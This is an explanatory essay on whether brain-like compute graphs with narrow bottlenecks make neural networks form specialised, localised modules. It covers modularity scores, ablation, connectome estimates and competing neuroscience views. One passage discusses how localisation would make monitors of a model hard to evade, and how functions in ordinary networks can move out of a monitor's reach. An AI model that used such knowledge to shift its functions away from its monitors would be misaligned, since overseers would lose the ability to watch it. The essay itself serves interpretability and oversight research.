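# Do brain-like architectures make neural networks form specialised modules?

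## What modules and specialisation are, and how they are measured

Artificial neural networks are computer programs that learn a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Their design is loosely based on the brain, where different regions do different work and relatively few nerve fibres run between them. One proposal in AI safety is that a general-purpose network with the same kind of wiring would also develop specialised parts, which would make it easier for people to understand and steer. Testing this proposal requires a precise definition of a specialised part and a way to detect one.

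### Units, weights, layers and training

A neural network consists of units, each of which holds a single number, its activity. To compute its activity, a unit multiplies the activity of each unit connected to it by a weight (the strength of that connection), adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that turns negative sums into zero. A weight of zero means there is no connection. Most networks arrange their units in layers. The first layer receives the input, such as the brightness of every pixel in a picture, each later layer works on the output of the layer before it, and the last gives the answer. In a recurrent network, units also feed one another in loops, so activity at one moment affects activity at the next. A network's compute graph is the map of which parts pass information to which others, and in what order.

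The designer usually fixes the compute graph, while the weights start as random numbers and change during training. The training program runs the network on an example, compares its answer with the right one, and calculates whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would have reduced the error. It then adjusts all the weights slightly in the directions that reduce the error, and repeats the process, often over many millions of examples. Ordinary training reduces only the error, so a network in which every unit contributes to every task scores as well as one in which different units handle different tasks, provided their answers are equally good.

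Most large language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each. In every layer, attention components copy information from one token's list to another's, and a block of ordinary units then processes each list separately. Both add their results to the list, and every later layer can use the whole list. In the standard design this wiring is dense, meaning that nearly all possible connections exist. The design fixes the order of the layers, but it doesn't set aside any part of the network for grammar or arithmetic.

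### Three claims that often run together

A module is a group of units that someone treats as one part, either because of its wiring or because of what it does. "The network is modular" can therefore mean at least three things.

Structural modularity is the degree to which connections are denser within groups of units than between them. It can be measured from the wiring diagram without running the network. Functional specialisation is the degree to which a group of units matters for some tasks and not for others. Functional localisation means that a function has a known place in the architecture, ideally the same place in every training run.

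A network can be divided into modules that are only weakly specialised. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, built small recurrent networks out of two modules of 25 units each. Each module received a picture of one handwritten digit. The network had to name one of the digits if both were odd or both even, and the other digit if one was odd and the other even. The modules could divide this task between them, because each can recognise its own digit and needs only to receive from the other whether the other digit is odd. But specialisation remained weak even when the networks had only about a ninth of the possible connections between modules, or roughly 70 in each direction. It rose sharply only when almost no connections were left.

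*Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025) describes recurrent networks whose training pushed two groups of units to carry different information, and it scores wiring and function separately. The published version reports that functional specialisation appeared before structural specialisation during training.

Specialisation can occur without localisation. Suppose two identical modules both receive both digits. After one training run, the left module might handle the first digit and the right module the second. After another run with different random starting weights, the roles might be swapped. Both networks divide the work perfectly, but someone examining a third trained copy still wouldn't know which module handles which digit. This is a real drawback if the modules were meant to let people know in advance which part to inspect.

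In the human brain, a function is localised if researchers can predict roughly where it will turn up. The fusiform face area, a patch on the underside of the temporal lobe, responds more strongly to faces than to other objects and lies in about the same spot in most people. Language draws on a set of regions that in most people lie in the frontal and temporal lobes of the left hemisphere. To find the borders of these regions in one person, researchers compare that person's brain activity when reading words and when reading nonwords. But Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) point out in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* that extensive study of the language network has found no reliable separation between grammar and word meaning, at least at the level of voxels, the small cubes of tissue that a scanner can tell apart.

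### The modularity score Q

The usual measure of structural modularity is a score called Q, which the physicists Mark Newman and Michelle Girvan introduced in 2004. It takes a network together with a proposed division of its units into groups:

$$Q = \sum_{c}\left[\frac{L_c}{m} - \left(\frac{d_c}{2m}\right)^2\right]$$

Here $m$ is the number of connections in the whole network, $L_c$ is the number with both ends inside group $c$, and $d_c$ is the number of connection ends attached to units in that group. The first term is the share of all connections that fall inside the group, and the second is the share expected by chance. The group has a fraction $d_c/2m$ of the ends, so if every connection were cut in half and the halves rejoined at random, the chance that both ends of a new connection land in the group would be about that fraction squared. *Communities and bottlenecks* (2012) explains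 the subtraction as a comparison with a random network in which every unit keeps its original number of connections.

For example, suppose six units form two triangles, with one extra connection joining a corner of one triangle to a corner of the other. This gives seven connections in total, so $m = 7$. Each triangle has three connections inside it. Two of its corners have two connections each and the third has three, so $d_c = 7$. Each triangle contributes 3/7 − (7/14)², or 0.429 − 0.25 = 0.179, and the two together give Q ≈ 0.36. The documentation for the *modularity* function in NetworkX, a Python library for analysing graphs, gives the same example and value. Worse groupings score lower. If one group contains only the two corners of one triangle that lack the extra connection, and the other group contains the remaining four units, Q falls to 0.12. If all six units are in a single group,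 Q is zero.

In real networks connections differ in strength, and researchers often put summed weights in place of the counts.

Q needs careful reading. For two equal modules with dense wiring inside and a fraction $p$ of the possible connections between them, Béna and Goodman derive

$$Q = \frac{1-p}{2(1+p)}$$

This is 0 when every possible link between the groups exists and 0.5 when none does. With $g$ equal groups the maximum is 1 − 1/$g$. A score of 0.4 is fairly close to the two-group maximum, yet it corresponds to $p$ of about 0.11, and removing nine tenths of those remaining links raises Q only to about 0.49. Q therefore changes little as the links become sparse, which is the range in which Béna and Goodman saw specialisation appear.

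Q also counts connections one at a time, whereas signals travel along chains of them. In the two triangles, activity can get from any unit to any other in at most three steps, even though only one connection joins the triangles. *Unifying Dynamical Systems and Graph Theory to Mechanistically Understand Computation* (2026) makes the general point that groups in the wiring become groups in function only if the many-step paths through the network follow the same boundaries.

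A network can have a high Q without having clusters in the ordinary sense. A chain of six units cut in the middle has a Q of 0.30, not far below the score for the two triangles. A chain of 100 units cut into ten equal stretches scores about 0.81. *Communities and bottlenecks* argues more generally that trees and treelike networks have high modularity. Fortunato and Barthélemy, in *Resolution limit in community detection*, add that what counts as a module under Q depends on the size of the whole network, so scores from networks of different sizes cannot be compared directly.

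### Measures of what a group does

Specialisation has no single agreed score. Researchers use several measures, and each fails in its own way.

Selectivity is the easiest to measure, since it only requires recording activity. *Physical Constraints and Functional Demands Shape Modular Neuromorphic Intelligence* (Béna, 2026), a doctoral thesis, takes a unit's average activity during each task, squares the distance of each average from the unit's overall mean, and rescales the results so that the largest is 1. If a unit averages 0.9 during task A and 0.3 during tasks B and C, its overall mean is 0.5 and its selectivity profile is 1, 0.25, 0.25. An algorithm can then group units with similar profiles, regardless of how they are wired.

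Correlated activity can be used to measure the specialisation of whole modules. Béna and Goodman ran their trained networks on many pairs of digits in which one digit stayed the same and the other varied. If a module's pattern of activity stays much the same, the module responds to the fixed digit and is largely unaffected by the other.

A learned weight mask identifies a small set of connections that is enough to perform a sub-task. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, froze all the weights of a trained network and gave each one an adjustable score. They kept only the top-scoring 5% of weights active, then trained the scores until the active weights could identify one particular digit, such as the first. They measured specialisation by the share of these weights in each module. If nearly all the weights for the first digit are in the left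 module, that module has specialised in the first digit.

Retraining from one module's output, also called probing, starts from a frozen network too. The experimenter attaches a new output layer to one module alone and trains that layer to name each digit in turn. If the module is specialised, the layer should name one digit well and the other poorly. In the 2021 experiments with modules of 100 units, however, a new output layer did excellently even when the recurrent weights were random and untrained, because the module's full activity still carried so much of the original picture. To prevent this, the experiments used a bottleneck, a link with far less bandwidth (fewer separate values to pass on in one step) than the module has inside. The bottleneck had five units between module and output, enough to carry the identity of the digit but too few to carry much of the image.

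Béna and Goodman (2025) combine such results into a single number, first rescaling each accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and perfection scores 1. Suppose an output layer on the left module identifies the first digit correctly 91% of the time and the second 37% of the time, where guessing would be correct 10% of the time. The rescaled values are 0.9 and 0.3, and their difference is 0.6. If the right module has the same values with the digits reversed, its difference is −0.6. The network's specialisation is half the gap between the two differences, which is again 0.6. If both modules favoured the first digit equally, the specialisation would be zero. The formula ignores the sign of the gap, so the score stays the same if the modules swap digits, and it therefore measures specialisation but not localisation.

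The measures give broadly similar results but differ in detail. In the 2021 networks, the correlation and retraining scores stayed flat until Q passed 0.49, while the weight-mask score began to rise at a lower Q. The level of separation at which modules appear to specialise therefore depends partly on the measure.

### Ablation and double dissociation

Ablation means disabling chosen units, or replacing their activity, to see which abilities suffer. Both brain research and AI interpretability (the study of how networks arrive at their outputs) use it. Ablation is a form of causal manipulation, which He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) list alongside functional localisation among the tools for studying how a system's physical parts carry out a computation.

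A double dissociation is the strongest pattern that ablation can produce, and Saha and colleagues call it the gold standard for establishing modularity in neuroscience. The accuracies below are invented, and describe a network that answers two questions about a picture. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing gives 50%.

| State of the network | Red or blue? | Circle or square? |
|---|---|---|
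| Intact | 96% | 94% |
| Module A ablated | 52% | 93% |
| Module B ablated | 95% | 49% |

The first two rows alone would show a single dissociation, which could arise simply because colour is the more fragile task and damage anywhere would impair it first. The last row rules this out, because damage to module B impairs shape and spares colour. Nineteenth-century neurologists found a similar pair of dissociations. Béna recounts that Paul Broca described in 1861 a patient with frontal lobe damage who could say only the syllable "tan" but still understood speech, and that Carl Wernicke soon afterwards linked damage in the left temporal lobe to the loss of comprehension with speech production preserved.

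Ablation is better evidence than correlation because it is an intervention. Suppose module B receives a copy of the colour signal that no later unit uses. Its activity would follow colour perfectly, so selectivity, correlated activity and a retrained output layer would all identify it as a colour module. Yet removing it would not affect how well the network names colours. Béna's thesis therefore uses selectivity to find candidate groups and ablation to test whether the network needs them.

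How one disables a group matters. Setting its activity to zero can put the rest of the network in a state that never occurs in normal use, and the damage may spread for that reason alone. Béna instead replaces a group's activity with its average, at one time step only, and records the loss of accuracy on each task. Two scores summarise the resulting table. Module specialisation is 1 if ablating a group harms a single task and 0 if it harms all tasks equally; with four tasks and damage split evenly between two of them, it is 0.5. Task localisation applies the same arithmetic in the other direction, to whether a task depends on one group or on all of them. (It describes concentration within one trained network, which is weaker than having the same place in every run.)

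Ablation can mislead as well. If two modules can each do a job alone, removing either one changes nothing, so both look useless. If a module only relays the input, removing it destroys an ability that other units provide. Béna and Goodman cite work showing that experiments which damage one part at a time, including double dissociations, can support wrong conclusions about causes. Testing combinations of parts helps, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of parts.

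Whether an ablation reveals specialisation also depends on what is ablated. In a network that performs a colour task and a shape task, one unit's activity might be the colour signal plus the shape signal, and another's the colour signal minus the shape signal. Neither unit is specialised, and disabling either harms both tasks. But the sum of their activities depends only on colour and the difference only on shape, so removing the sum while leaving the difference intact would produce a clean dissociation. Saha and colleagues search systematically for such combinations. In one recurrent network trained on 11 cognitive tasks, their index of double dissociation for a pair of unrelated tasks was 0.00 when they ablated sets of units, 0.37 when they allowed a rotation (combinations at right angles to one another) and 0.47 when they allowed more general combinations.

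This notion of a module is wider than a group of units, and it matters less in a debate about wiring. A combination spread over every unit has no region of its own in the compute graph, so no narrow link could separate it from the rest of the network. Such a network can have separable functions that a person can find and disable with the right mathematics, without structural modularity or localisation to particular units.

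### Why a result needs a comparison network

None of these numbers means much by itself. *Community detection on complex networks based on a new centrality indicator* (2020) notes that some random networks, which have no real groups, reach unreasonably large values of Q. This happens partly because researchers seldom know the groups beforehand, so they use an algorithm that tries many divisions and keeps one with a high score. Some parts of a random network are denser than others by chance, and the algorithm can pick these out as groups. To account for this, researchers can generate random networks with the same number of units and connections, run the same search on them, and check whether the trained network scores higher.

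A comparison network with the same number of connections may still not be a fair match. In an untrained network of ten equally wide layers, where every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, grouping the layers into neighbouring pairs gives a Q of 0.35. That is almost the score of the two triangles, and it arises only because connections run from each layer to the next. Compared with a random graph without layers, this network would therefore look modular. *A Path Already Walked*, a preliminary position paper without experiments, argues that graph claims about transformers need a comparison that preserves the architecture, the density of connections, the number of connections per unit and the order of the layers. That seems right, and it is a stricter standard than a plain random graph.

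Functional measures need their own baseline, usually the same network before training. Weight masks can find subnetworks that perform well even in an untrained network with random weights, so Béna and Goodman checked in 2021 that their masks did substantially better on trained networks.

Testing whether a certain kind of wiring causes specialisation requires a second trained network that lacks the wiring but matches the first in everything else. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) warns that architectural separation does not guarantee meaningful roles for the modules. A high specialisation score in a separated network proves little if an unseparated one trained on the same tasks scores equally high. Béna's thesis uses this paired design. It matches each network penalised for long connections with one that has the same task, size and random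 seed but no distance penalty, and tests the differences within pairs.

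## The view that brain-like wiring produces specialised modules

Nathan Helm-Burger, who studied neuroscience in graduate school and later turned to AI safety, proposed a new design for AI models based on maps of the human brain's long-range connections. He presented it in *Bottlenecks in the Brain*, a seminar talk for the Foresight Institute's neurotechnology group. He expects networks with a brain-like compute graph to localise functions much better than existing ones do. He argues that if they also performed as well, people could understand and steer them far more easily.

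### Which parts of the proposal are on record

In the talk's four-sentence abstract, Helm-Burger writes that recent data from the Human Connectome Project, which has used MRI to map the brain connections of more than a thousand people, reveal surprisingly narrow bottlenecks. He describes a modular brain with "a mix of highly dynamic boundaries and static bottlenecks". This probably means that the border of a brain area can shift with experience while the long-range links between areas stay as they are. The abstract does not give the number of modules, any sizes or a wiring diagram.

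Comments on AI safety forums contain a much longer version of the argument. One commenter mentions having studied the brain's compute graph for AI alignment, which fits Helm-Burger, who comments on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety researchers. But this doesn't establish that he wrote these comments, so the longer argument is a reconstruction of his view and may differ from it in places. In this version, designers would keep the large blocks of weights that networks use today, but connect them in fixed ways, put deliberate bottlenecks between them, and limit how far training can change the wiring.

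A still more specific version alternates wide, sparse modules with narrow, dense ones and adds feedback pathways between them. This goes beyond both the abstract and the comments, and is useful mainly because it allows some arithmetic. The feedback, at least, has a clear biological model. *Top-down feedback in deep neural networks leads to functional differences* reports that such pathways are found throughout the brain and that most artificial networks lack them.

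### Why functions stay in the same place in the brain

The substantia nigra, a small midbrain structure that helps to control movement, is in the same place and has much the same function in everyone, and other species have it too. Many areas of the cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, are nearly as predictable. Researchers who study a trained neural network have no comparable map of which parts do what.

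On the reconstructed view, the difference lies in how little the brain can rewire itself. A neuron collects signals through short branches called dendrites and sends its output along a fibre called an axon. One commenter imagines a neuron enlarged to the size of a house in San Diego, with dendrites spreading through its neighbourhood and an axon reaching across the country to a neighbourhood in Manhattan. Learning can move either end by a few houses, but it can't move the axon to the other end of Manhattan. Genes set most of these destinations before birth, and most of the brain adds no new neurons afterwards, so nearly all later learning consists of changing the strength of connections and, very locally, which neurons connect.

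Recovery from a stroke fits this view. People who lose a patch of cortex often regain part of the lost ability, and the commenter attributes this mainly to surviving neurons along the edge of the damage. These neurons move their connections further than usual, perhaps five times as far, but not across the brain.

The same commenter imagines surgeons removing half of an infant's prefrontal cortex, which supports planning, and adding the same amount of tissue to the visual cortex. If cortex were all-purpose material, the child's brain would reassign the surplus and restore the usual proportions. The commenter predicts instead that the remaining prefrontal cortex would gain perhaps 2% in area from its neighbours, and the child would grow up with excellent vision and very poor planning. This thought experiment illustrates what the view implies, but nobody has run the experiment and the 2% is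 a guess, so it isn't evidence for the view.

There is some evidence that people share the same long-range wiring. Pathak, Menon and Sinha (2021), in *Uncovering the invariant structural organization of the human connectome*, compared the connection maps of 196 people. They found that links present in more people tend to be stronger on average, and they split the typical map into a stable, shared component and a highly variable one on top of it. So the claim of fixed wiring holds for part of the map. For the proposal to work, the links that determine what an area does must belong to the stable part, which the split does not establish.

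This view matters for AI safety because it bears on how reliably a network can be monitored. A person might want to hide fear from a neuroscientist who has electrodes in the right parts of their brain. The commenter thinks that even with practice and a live view of the recordings, the person could learn to feel less fear but couldn't move the same fear to another part of the brain. A monitor on a known part of the brain would therefore be hard to evade. In an ordinary neural network, a function may form in any of many places, in several at once or across layers, and retraining may move it. If a designer could give a network the brain's restrictions, a monitor or an adjustment aimed at one module would continue to reach the intended function. Critics reply that an artificial network's wiring is already fixed and that its functions still vary, because changing the strengths of the connections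 is enough to change them.

### How narrow the brain's links are

Helm-Burger's claim about bottlenecks concerns how many axons run between areas of the human cortex. The best estimate comes from Burke Rosen and Eric Halgren. In *An estimation of the absolute number of axons* (2022), they point out that nobody had determined this number before, although neuroscientists give the tracts that connect these areas a central role.

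Rosen and Halgren used diffusion MRI data, which measure how water moves through tissue. Water moves more easily along nerve fibres than across them, so the scan indicates which way the fibres run at each point, and software can trace likely routes between brain areas. The number of traced routes gives only a relative strength for each link. To convert these strengths into numbers of axons, Rosen and Halgren used the corpus callosum, the thick bundle that joins the two hemispheres, because anatomists have measured its fibre density in actual tissue. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the bundle contains 200 million axons and the links running through it have a total strength of 100 million units. Each unit would represent two axons, so a link of strength 3,100 elsewhere in the brain would have about 6,200 axons.

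Rosen and Halgren's median estimate is about 6,200 axons between two areas in the same hemisphere and about 1,300 between two areas in opposite hemispheres. Even areas that work closely together can have few direct connections. Wernicke's area and Broca's area are both involved in language, and two large bundles of fibres run between their regions of the brain, but Rosen and Halgren estimate that fewer than 5% of the axons in the trunk of those bundles connect the two areas.

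These numbers are small compared with the number of neurons in each area. The human cortex has about 16 billion neurons. Divided evenly among the 360 areas of one widely used map, that is about 45 million per area, so a median link within a hemisphere has roughly one axon for every 7,000 neurons in the area at either end. If all 179 of an area's links within the hemisphere were of median size, they would total about 1.1 million axons, equal to 2.5% of the number of neurons in the area. The true total could be higher, because the largest links may be much larger than the median.

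A commenter in the forum discussion estimated the number of axons connecting two areas from the structure of the cortex, where neurons form small columns of 80 to 100 cells and groups of these form larger columns. The commenter assumed an area of 10 million neurons, which gives about 100,000 small columns. The first two visual areas, which are neighbours and work closely together, would be connected by roughly one axon from every small column, or about 100,000. Two distant areas might be connected by one from every large column, or about 1,000. These are rough estimates, but Rosen and Halgren's median falls between them. Another participant asked how so few long-range axons could fill about half of the brain's volume. The reply was that each of these axons is long, and wide because of its insulating sheath, so a modest number fills a lot of space.

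All the estimates from diffusion MRI are uncertain. The scanner divides the brain into cubes about two millimetres across, each of which can contain hundreds of thousands of axons running in more than one direction. The tracing software sometimes produces biologically implausible routes and misses real ones. Researchers have no agreed threshold for treating a faint link as absent, and every faint link they keep pulls the median down. To convert traced strength into numbers of axons, Rosen and Halgren also assume that a unit of strength represents as many axons within a hemisphere as it does in the corpus callosum. Diffusion MRI can't show which way signals travel, so the number of axons in one direction may be well below the estimate.

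The main conclusion could survive quite large errors, since a typical link with ten times as many axons would still have only one for every 700 neurons. It is less clear how much this limits the flow of information. Rosen and Halgren suggest that detailed information might travel between areas through a few exceptionally strong long-range links, or through chains of the dense local connections that join neighbouring patches of cortex. If it travels mostly through chains, two areas with a thin direct link can still communicate, but by a slower route. A participant in the forum discussion asked about this, and also whether neurons near the border of two areas might connect freely across it, but got no clear answer. Rosen and Halgren's work therefore supports the claim that direct links are narrow much better than the claim that areas are cut off from one another.

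### Predicting what an area does from its connections

Narrow links would produce a stable map of functions only if an area's connections were related to what it does. The most direct evidence comes from *Structural Connectivity Fingerprints Predict Cortical Selectivity for Multiple Visual Categories across Cortex* (2015), in which Osher, Saxe and colleagues tried to predict brain activity from wiring alone. They scanned 30 people and analysed 26, excluding those who moved too much. A scanner recorded each person's brain activity while they watched three-second film clips of faces, bodies, landscapes, objects and scrambled objects. Diffusion scans mapped the same people's connections.

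The software divided each cortex into 148 regions. For every voxel, or small cube of tissue, within a region, the researchers calculated the strength of its connection to each of the other regions, which gave the voxel a "fingerprint" of 147 numbers. They then looked for the set of coefficients that best turned fingerprints into responses:

$$\hat{y}_v = \sum_{j=1}^{147} \beta_j\, c_{vj}$$

Here $c_{vj}$ is the strength of voxel $v$'s connection to region $j$, $\beta_j$ is region $j$'s coefficient, and $\hat{y}_v$ is the predicted response, for example how much more strongly the voxel responds to faces than to objects. The equation omits a constant term for simplicity. In this example, a positive coefficient means voxels with a strong connection to region $j$ tend to respond more to faces.

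To avoid testing the coefficients on the data used to fit them, the researchers fitted them on everyone in one group except one person, predicted that person's responses from their connections, and repeated this for each person. They then applied the final coefficients to a second, separate group. They gave the procedure no information about where in the region a voxel was. For comparison, they also predicted each person's activity from the average activity of other people, which is the obvious way to guess what part of someone's brain does without scanning it in action.

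Osher and colleagues report that connections alone could predict individual people's responses to all four categories and account for some of the differences between people. In 2012, Zeynep Saygin, Osher and others had done the same for faces in the fusiform gyrus, the fold that contains the fusiform face area. Extending the result beyond faces matters because faces could have been a special case. Primates depend on recognising faces, and some evidence suggests that the brain machinery for this develops with little or no experience of them.

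A later study by Kelly Hiersche, Saygin and Osher covers a much wider range of brain functions. According to ScienceBlog's *Your Brain's Wiring Reveals What Each Region Actually Does*, the researchers used connection data from 1,018 people in the Human Connectome Project to predict activity for 33 mental processes, including speech, decision-making and listening to music. The activity maps came from NeuroQuery, an online tool that generates the pattern to expect for a given process. This allowed the study to cover many processes, but its predictions concern what usually happens in a region, not what happened in each of the 1,018 brains, so the 2015 study is the better test of individual differences.

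Osher told ScienceBlog that the new results support the widely held hypothesis that connectivity determines function. They do, but prediction can't establish the hypothesis, because an area's function may also shape its connections. Someone could guess from a road map which district of a city contains the port, even if the port was there before most of the roads. The adults in the 2015 study were 26 years old on average, so there had been plenty of time for use to change an area's connections. Hiersche speculates that continual use explains why the link between wiring and function was tightest for memory and executive function (planning and self-control), which take many years to mature.

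A common cause could also produce the correlation. Chemical signals in the developing brain might give a patch of tissue both its connections and the cell types that suit it to a certain job. Position also complicates the interpretation, because neighbouring voxels tend to have similar connections and functions. A fingerprint therefore partly reveals where a voxel is, even when researchers withhold its location.

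Evidence about timing helps to separate these explanations. Osher and colleagues predict that if wiring directs the development of function, differences in connections should appear before differences in function. Saygin and colleagues later found this order in children learning to read. Connections measured at about age five, before the children could read, predicted where an area that responds to written words would appear at about age eight. An earlier cause that shaped both the connections and the area could still explain this result.

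An experiment on animals is stronger evidence of causation. Mriganka Sur and colleagues redirected fibres from the eyes of newborn ferrets so that visual signals reached the auditory cortex, and cells there came to respond to light. Osher and colleagues cite their 1988 paper for the hypothesis that connections instruct development. Changing the wiring changed the function, but it also changed what information the tissue received. The experiment therefore can't show whether the wiring or the information matters for an artificial network, where a designer can vary them separately.

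None of these studies tested whether narrow links matter. They examined which regions an area connects to and how strongly. A brain with the same pattern of links but a hundred times as many axons in each might be just as predictable, so Helm-Burger's proposal also relies on a mathematical argument for the bottlenecks.

### What a narrow link does to a computation

In the reconstructed design with wide and narrow modules, a module of 10,000 units would have 100 million possible connections among its units, counting both directions and each unit's connection to itself. With 1% of those connections, it would need a million weights, the same number as a module of 1,000 units with every possible connection. The two modules would require the same number of multiplications in each step, but they are suited to different work.

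| | Wide, sparse module | Narrow, dense module |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Share of possible connections | 1% | 100% |
| Weights | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Average inputs per unit from within the module | 100 | 1,000 |
| Separate values it can pass on in one step | up to 10,000 | up to 1,000 |

The wide module can hold ten times as many values at once, while the narrow one can combine every value with every other in a single step. Sparse wiring slows this mixing only slightly. If the wide module's connections are random, a change in one unit reaches about 100 others after one step, roughly 63% of the module after two and nearly all of it after three. Sparse wiring therefore doesn't divide a module into parts unless the connections also cluster.

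The links between modules need weights too. Connecting all 10,000 wide units to all 1,000 narrow ones would take 10 million weights, ten times as many as either module has inside, so a designer who wants to save weights has to make these links sparse too. At 1% density, the links from the wide module to the narrow one take 100,000 weights, and each narrow unit receives about 100 inputs. Feedback links of the same density take another 100,000.

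Now place a narrow module between two wide ones, with no other route from one to the other. Whatever the first wide module computes, the second can receive at most 1,000 values per step about it. In general, let $\mathbf{x}$ be the activity of the $n$ units in the sending module and $\mathbf{u}$ the activity of $k$ units that form the link:

$$\mathbf{u} = f(W\mathbf{x})$$

$W$ is a table of weights with $k$ rows and $n$ columns, and $f$ is the simple function that each unit applies to its sum. Everything beyond the link depends on $\mathbf{x}$ only through the $k$ numbers in $\mathbf{u}$, so if two patterns of activity in the sending module give the same $\mathbf{u}$, the receiving module can't respond differently to them in that step. Such patterns always exist when $k$ is smaller than $n$, because at least $n - k$ independent directions of change in $\mathbf{x}$ leave $W\mathbf{x}$ unchanged.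 For example, if the sending module has 10,000 units and the link carries 100 numbers, at least 9,900 independent directions of change have no effect on the receiving module in that step.

Real networks store numbers with limited precision, often 16 bits each. With unlimited precision, a single number could encode any amount of information, but at 16 bits, 100 units can transmit at most 1,600 bits per step, compared with 160,000 for the whole module. Over 100 steps, the module could still send all its original values, 100 at a time, if it could store them until they were sent.

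A narrow link between modules should favour keeping a computation inside one of them. Suppose a calculation takes ten steps and each step depends on 1,000 values from the step before. A single large module can do it in ten steps and send on only the answer. If two modules split the calculation, each needs 500 values from the other at every stage. With a link of 100 units in each direction, that exchange takes five steps instead of one, so the whole calculation takes nearly five times as long. A network that must produce its output after a fixed number of steps would therefore make more errors if it split the calculation. Training should therefore tend to keep the calculation in one module.

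The argument depends on how much information the modules need to exchange. When a task divides into parts that need to exchange only a single fact, the link between modules can be fairly narrow without hurting performance, so there is no pressure during training to rearrange the work. The argument also depends on bandwidth rather than the number of connections. When specialisation was weak in Béna and Goodman's small networks, modules of 25 units still had about 70 connections in each direction between them. That is more than enough for all 25 units to pass on their values, so the bandwidth could still be complete even though the wiring was sparse.

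A brain-like model could copy either the ratio of axons to neurons in the cortex's links or the absolute number of axons per link. In the example, the narrow module gives the wide ones a link one tenth of their width. By the rough comparison above, a typical direct link in the cortex has one axon for every 7,000 neurons. At that ratio, a module of 10,000 units would get links of one or two units. Keeping the absolute number would give it links of 6,200 units, which would hardly be bottlenecks. Helm-Burger's abstract does not specify which one a model should copy, and the predicted effect on specialisation is very different in the two cases.

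Even a link of the right width only encourages the network to keep each job in one module. It doesn't determine which module does which job. If the modules are interchangeable, that depends on the random starting weights, as with the two identical modules that could swap digits. To put a function in a known place, a designer has to make the modules differ in the compute graph. Brain regions differ partly in the inputs they receive. For example, fibres from the eyes lead through a relay to the visual cortex. A designer could likewise send images to one module and sound to another, or connect only the module meant for planning to the output. Modules several steps away from any input or output would have less to distinguish them, and they are likely to do the abstract reasoning that safety researchers most want to find.

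### What the proposal predicts

No published experiment appears to have built and tested the whole design. The abstract contains a claim about localisation and a condition about performance, and the argument for bottlenecks includes a further claim about specialisation. Each can be restated as a testable prediction.

If bottlenecks cause specialisation, a network with a brain-like graph should show stronger double dissociations than a network with a random graph of equal sparsity. The two networks should differ only in how their connections are arranged, because sparsity alone might encourage specialisation. In the invented colour-and-shape example, ablating either module lowered performance by about 45 percentage points on one task and 1 on the other. If ablating either group in the random network's best pair lowered performance by 25 points on one task and 15 on the other, the gap between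 the networks would be evidence for the proposal. The random network has no marked modules, so the experimenters would have to search for its best groups and search the brain-like network in the same way. Otherwise they might find a difference only because they had divided one network along its module boundaries and the other at random.

If the proposal is right, the same function should also appear in the same place across training runs. With eight modules that are equally likely to take a function, two runs would agree on its location one time in eight by chance. Runs of a brain-like network should agree much more often than that, and more often than runs of a comparison network with the same entry points. The entry points have to match because a module that is the only one to receive pictures will do some visual processing in every run, whether or not the links beyond it are narrow. Researchers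 could run a more demanding test based on Osher and colleagues' method. They would train ten copies from different random starting weights, use nine to learn which positions in the graph go with which functions, and then predict where each function is in the tenth before examining it. If the predictions were accurate, safety researchers could know where to look in a model before anyone had analysed it, which is what they want from localisation.

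Helm-Burger says the practical benefits depend on the new architecture proving competitive with existing models. A fair comparison would give both designs the same training data and computing time, which is a stricter requirement than the same number of weights. The wide and narrow modules in the example each have a million weights, but current AI chips handle dense blocks of numbers much more efficiently than scattered ones, so the wide module would probably run more slowly. A brain-like network could therefore pass both tests of specialisation and still need too much computing time to be a practical replacement for a transformer.

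## The view that tasks, not wiring, produce specialisation

Narrow links may be unnecessary if the tasks themselves make a network specialise. On this view, a system that has to do several very different things usually does them best with separate parts, so a good learning process will tend to produce them whatever the initial wiring.

### Kanwisher's question

Nancy Kanwisher, the neuroscientist whose group discovered the fusiform face area, has spent decades mapping specialised brain regions. In a seminar abstract, she notes that earlier findings don't explain why, computationally, a brain should be so specialised, or why it has areas for faces, places and bodies but apparently not for snakes.

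Kanwisher, Khosla and Dobs (2023), in *Using artificial neural networks to ask ‘why’ questions of minds and brains*, describe training an artificial network to do a human task as well as possible, then checking whether it resembles the brain. If it does, the shared feature probably exists because it helps with the task. Katharina Dobs trained one network on faces and objects together, and some of its units came to deal specifically with faces. According to Michalowski (2022), in *An optimized solution for face recognition*, Kanwisher concluded that the brain has a separate system for faces because "that is what an optimized solution looks like".

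Task demands would explain why a brain separates faces from other objects, but not why the face area is in about the same place in nearly everyone.

### The cortex as a universal learner

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience on AI safety forums, favours the universal learning hypothesis, which holds that genes supply the brain's systems for learning and reward, a rough layout and a small library of simple circuits. On this view, people learn everything else, and the signals that reach a region of cortex determine its task. The rival evolved modularity hypothesis holds that each region has complex inborn circuitry for its own task.

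One of Cannell's arguments is that the genome is too small to specify every connection in the human brain. In a worm with a few hundred neurons, genes could in principle determine all the wiring. But he estimates that the human brain has about 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections. Picking out one neuron among 100 billion takes 37 bits, so listing where every connection goes would take nearly 4,000 trillion bits. The human genome holds about 6 billion. Genes must therefore rely on rules that are applied repeatedly as the brain grows, and a large region need not have more inborn detail than a small one. This rules out a complete inborn wiring diagram, but a short rule could still partly prepare a region for a particular task, for example by giving it a crude template for faces.

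A critic asked Cannell why the same functions turn up in the same places in different people if cortex is so general. Artificial networks that start from different random weights don't arrange themselves alike. Cannell replied that location could explain much of the pattern, and that the first visual area becomes visual because visual signals arrive there. He added that every function has a best location, which depends on the length of the connections it needs and the delays they cause.

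Wiring is therefore still important in his account, because long-range connections determine which signals each region receives. He could accept most of Helm-Burger's picture of the brain and still doubt that the links have to be narrow.

### Circuits that evolved under changing goals

In 2005 Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon reported that changing a network's task could make its wiring modular. They used simulated evolution, in which a program repeatedly copies the best of many candidate designs with small random changes. *Facilitated Variation* (2008) describes the method for logic circuits.

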